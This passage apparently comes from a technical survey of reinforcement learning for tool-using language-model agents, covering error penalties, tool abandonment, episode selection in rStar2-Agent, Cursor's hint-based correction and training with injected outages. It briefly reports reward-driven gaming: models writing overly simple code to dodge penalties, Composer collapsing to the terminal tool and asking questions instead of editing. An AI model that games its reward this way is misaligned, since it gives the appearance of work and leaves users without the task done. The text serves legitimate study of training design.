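where $x$ is a weighted sum of the tokens, tool calls and turns in the episode, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. The penalty grows more slowly as the episode gets longer. If, for example, $k = 1$, $q = 0.5$ and each call adds 1 to $x$, one more call costs 0.47 after three calls but only 0.10 after ninety-nine. A retry counts as effort even if a service outage made it necessary, and it costs the most on short, easy tasks. The effect is probably small when outages are rare.

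### Whether penalties drive agents away from tools

When errors count against an agent, it can improve its score by writing better calls, but also by making fewer or simpler calls. The agent in *Learning to Present* fell back on a harmless status check, although the reward for checking the status may also have encouraged this.

In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) tested a penalty for failed code. They trained models to solve competition mathematics problems by writing Python, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. In one run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they also subtracted 0.5 from the reward of any response containing code that failed to execute. This did not improve accuracy. They suspect that the penalty led the model to write overly simple code that was less likely to fail but also less useful, though they did not measure the code's complexity.

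If code fails to run with probability $f$, the penalty lowers the expected reward for writing code by $0.5f$. The reward for a correct answer is 2 higher than for a wrong one, so the model gains from writing code only if doing so raises its accuracy by more than $0.25f$. If 40% of its programs fail, code has to raise accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Early in training, when its programs fail often, a model could therefore learn to avoid code on problems where code would have been moderately useful.

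The penalty may also have been unnecessary. In the standard runs, which did not use it, the share of responses with code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 steps, and a growing share of that code ran successfully. Correct answers included working code more often than wrong answers did, so the reward for correct answers already favoured working code.

The Cursor Research Team noticed that Composer 2 would sometimes "collapse to using the terminal tool only" during training, and occasionally added rewards to correct such behaviour. The team also penalised poor tool calls, such as creating a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* does not identify the cause of the collapse. Penalties and strict argument checks could explain it, because a terminal command is a single piece of text and is rarely malformed, whereas an editing tool has several arguments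 that can be wrong. But a terminal can also do most of what the other tools do, so the model may have used it because it was convenient.

*Learning When Not to Act* (2026), which studies how to reduce unnecessary tool use, warns that strong penalties early in training can produce agents that avoid tools altogether. However, those penalties are based on the number of calls, even if every call works. A penalty on errors doesn't limit how often an agent uses tools, provided it uses them correctly.

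Agents can also abandon tools when there is no penalty. In *ParaVT* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions about videos, the average number of tool calls fell from 2.5 to zero within seven training steps under ordinary GRPO. A penalty for skipping the tools kept the agents calling them. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), an agent that could zoom in on parts of an image did so in about 20% of cases early in training and later stopped. Losing the tool seems to have done little harm, since the agent's final accuracy was about one point higher than that of an agent that never had it (58.1%).

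*Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) offers an explanation. If an agent rarely uses a tool, a group of attempts may contain only one or two that do, and when all of these fail, training discourages the tool. For example, if the agent uses the tool in 20% of its attempts and succeeds in 20% of those, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one successful attempt with the tool is $1 - 0.96^8$, or 28%. The paper proposes starting new attempts from a point where the agent has already decided to call the tool. With eight such attempts and the same success rate, the chance rises to 83%.

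A fall in tool use therefore does not prove that a penalty caused it. Testing this would require a matching run without the penalty and a comparison of how often the agent used its tools in each run. Li and colleagues had the matching run but compared only accuracy. The claim that scoring errors makes agents avoid tools is plausible and follows from the arithmetic, but there is little direct evidence for it.

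### Correcting errors without lowering the reward

*rStar2-Agent* rejects penalties on tool errors, arguing that they would invite exploitation and discourage the model from exploring early in training. To reduce the errors, which remained common in successful episodes under plain GRPO, it instead changes which successful episodes the trainer uses.

For each problem, the model makes 32 attempts and the trainer keeps 16. It keeps a random half of the failed attempts and half of the successful ones, favoring successes with fewer tool errors and formatting problems. If 12 attempts succeed and 20 fail, it keeps 6 successes and 10 failures, so the group's success rate stays at 37.5% and the selection does not distort the baseline. Formatting aside, a successful attempt in which 10% of tool calls failed is five times as likely to be kept as one in which 50% failed.

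A successful attempt with no tool calls has no tool errors, so this method could easily have favoured attempts that avoided the tool. To prevent this, the trainer treats such an attempt as if half of its calls had failed. This is probably important, because the selection would otherwise encourage the model to avoid the tool, as a penalty on errors would.

The method gave higher accuracy than plain GRPO on the 2024 and 2025 AIME throughout 300 training steps, with shorter answers. Tool errors in successful episodes also kept falling instead of levelling off. The comparison somewhat favours the method because it chose its 16 attempts from 32, while plain GRPO generated only 16.

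*rStar2-Agent* calls these errors "environment noise", but they mostly come from incorrect code the model wrote. Its tool service handled up to 45,000 calls per training step and answered in 0.3 seconds on average, so outages were probably rare. The method would handle outages poorly, because an attempt that failed because of one would be as likely to stay in the group as any other failure, with a reward of zero.

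The developers also tried making the trainer less likely to keep successful attempts that contained repeated text. This lowered the model's reasoning scores, because some of the repetition was useful. For example, the model might run nearly the same program twice with different inputs to check a result. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which trains customer-service agents, could also penalize useful repetition. It subtracts 0.1 for a malformed call and 0.15 each time the agent immediately repeats an identical call. The second penalty is meant to stop loops, but repeating a call is also the right response to a brief timeout. The paper does not test the penalties separately, so their effect on retries is unknown.

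For Composer 2.5, Cursor developed a way to correct a single bad tool call. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, receives the message "Tool not found", and carries on. One such error among hundreds of calls hardly affects the final reward, so the trainer goes back to that turn and inserts a hint that lists the available tools. With the hint in context, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. The trainer then moves the model's probabilities without the hint toward those with it, for that turn only.

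This method shows the agent what to do instead, whereas a penalty only makes the bad call less likely. It also leaves the reward for the whole episode unchanged, so the agent has no extra reason to avoid hard tasks or complicated tools. Cursor used it for many kinds of behaviour but published no measurements of its effect on tool errors. A similar hint might teach an agent how to respond to an outage, for instance by waiting or using another tool.

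### Training with injected outages

Some researchers deliberately cause random faults during training, so they know the agent did not cause them. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan trips with search tools for flights, hotels and similar information. They randomly replaced tool results with a message saying the tool was unavailable. They applied no penalty for these errors, and the final reward depended on the quality of the travel plan.

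When the models were then tested without faults, training with a failure rate of up to 5% per call had little effect on the final success rate. At 10%, training was slower and less stable, and the success rate dropped significantly. The example episodes that prepared the model for reinforcement learning contained about nine tool calls each. At that length, a 5% rate causes at least one failure in 37% of episodes, and a 10% rate does so in 61%. Agents can therefore learn well even when many of their episodes contain a failure, if they see the error and can continue.

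Wu and colleagues attribute the drop at 10% to too few successful episodes for the model to learn from. The model might also have learned to rely less on its tools, but they report planning scores, not how often it called tools. They ran the test without faults, so it also cannot show whether the models had become better at handling outages.

In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this on customer-service tasks for an online shop. They used nine kinds of fault, including timeouts, server errors and results with outdated or missing data. Each call had a 40% chance of a fault, with at most five faults per episode and two in a row for the same tool. In some training episodes they also blocked one tool completely, so the agent had to find another way, and in others they made the task impossible.

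The agent's prompt could also include recovery notes, which listed tools that could replace one another, rules for when to retry or stop, and how often episodes had recovered after each kind of error. The table gives success rates for a 4-billion-parameter model on 402 new tasks. For the last column, the researchers added tools that offered other ways to find the same information.

| Training and notes | No faults | Faults, usual tools | Faults, extra tools |
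|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without notes | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Untrained, with notes | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained with faults, without notes | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Trained with faults, with notes | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

Training raised the success rate under faults by 6 to 7 percentage points and left it almost unchanged without them, so the gain seems to come from better recovery rather than general practice at the task. The notes had a larger effect, adding 17 points with the usual tools and no training. For a larger 8-billion-parameter model, training added 4 points under faults with the usual tools, but the success rate without faults fell from 58.3% to 56.8%.

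Chen, Nguyen and colleagues gave no reward for stopping when a task was impossible, because the agent might then have stopped too early on tasks it could solve. This avoided the kind of incentive that led Composer to ask questions instead of editing. They did penalise repetition, reducing the reward to zero for four or more identical calls. Random faults never hit the same tool more than twice in a row, so the third identical call normally worked and the agent had no need to reach the limit. A trainer who wants to prevent loops without punishing sensible retries needs to match the limit to the length of the outages.

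An agent that has never seen an outage may give up when it meets one, even if it has never been penalised for errors. *AgentRobustBench* answers a model's first tool call with an error and checks whether the model tries again. Across 21 models, such errors lowered accuracy by roughly 30%. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on examples with typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions, but no outages. This recovered about 27% of the accuracy that the same model lost to outages when trained on clean examples. They attribute this to more persistent retrying, but the tasks need only one correct call, so the result may not carry over to long episodes.

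The choice of injected faults also affects what the agent learns. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) ran agents on nine benchmarks and recorded 177,700 tool results, of which 24,510 (14%) were errors. It sorted the errors into eight families and injected these into training in equal proportions, so that the agent would get enough practice with the rare ones. This is a good way to teach recovery, but it makes rare faults look common, so an agent could learn to avoid a tool that rarely fails that way in practice.

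In the experiments of Wu and colleagues and of Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, an outage affects the reward mainly through the outcome of the task. ToRL and *SENTINEL* penalise the error itself, but their penalties are intended for the agent's own mistakes. If such a penalty also applied to outages, each call would lower the agent's expected reward. With 20 calls per episode, an outage rate of 5% and a deduction of 0.1 for every failed call, the agent would lose an average of $20 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.1$ per episode. If success is worth 1, an agent that used no tools could succeed up to 10 percentage points less often and still score as well. To measure the effect, a researcher could inject the same outages into three training runs and compare tool use, error rates and task success. One run would penalise every error, one would penalise only invalid calls, and one would have no penalties.
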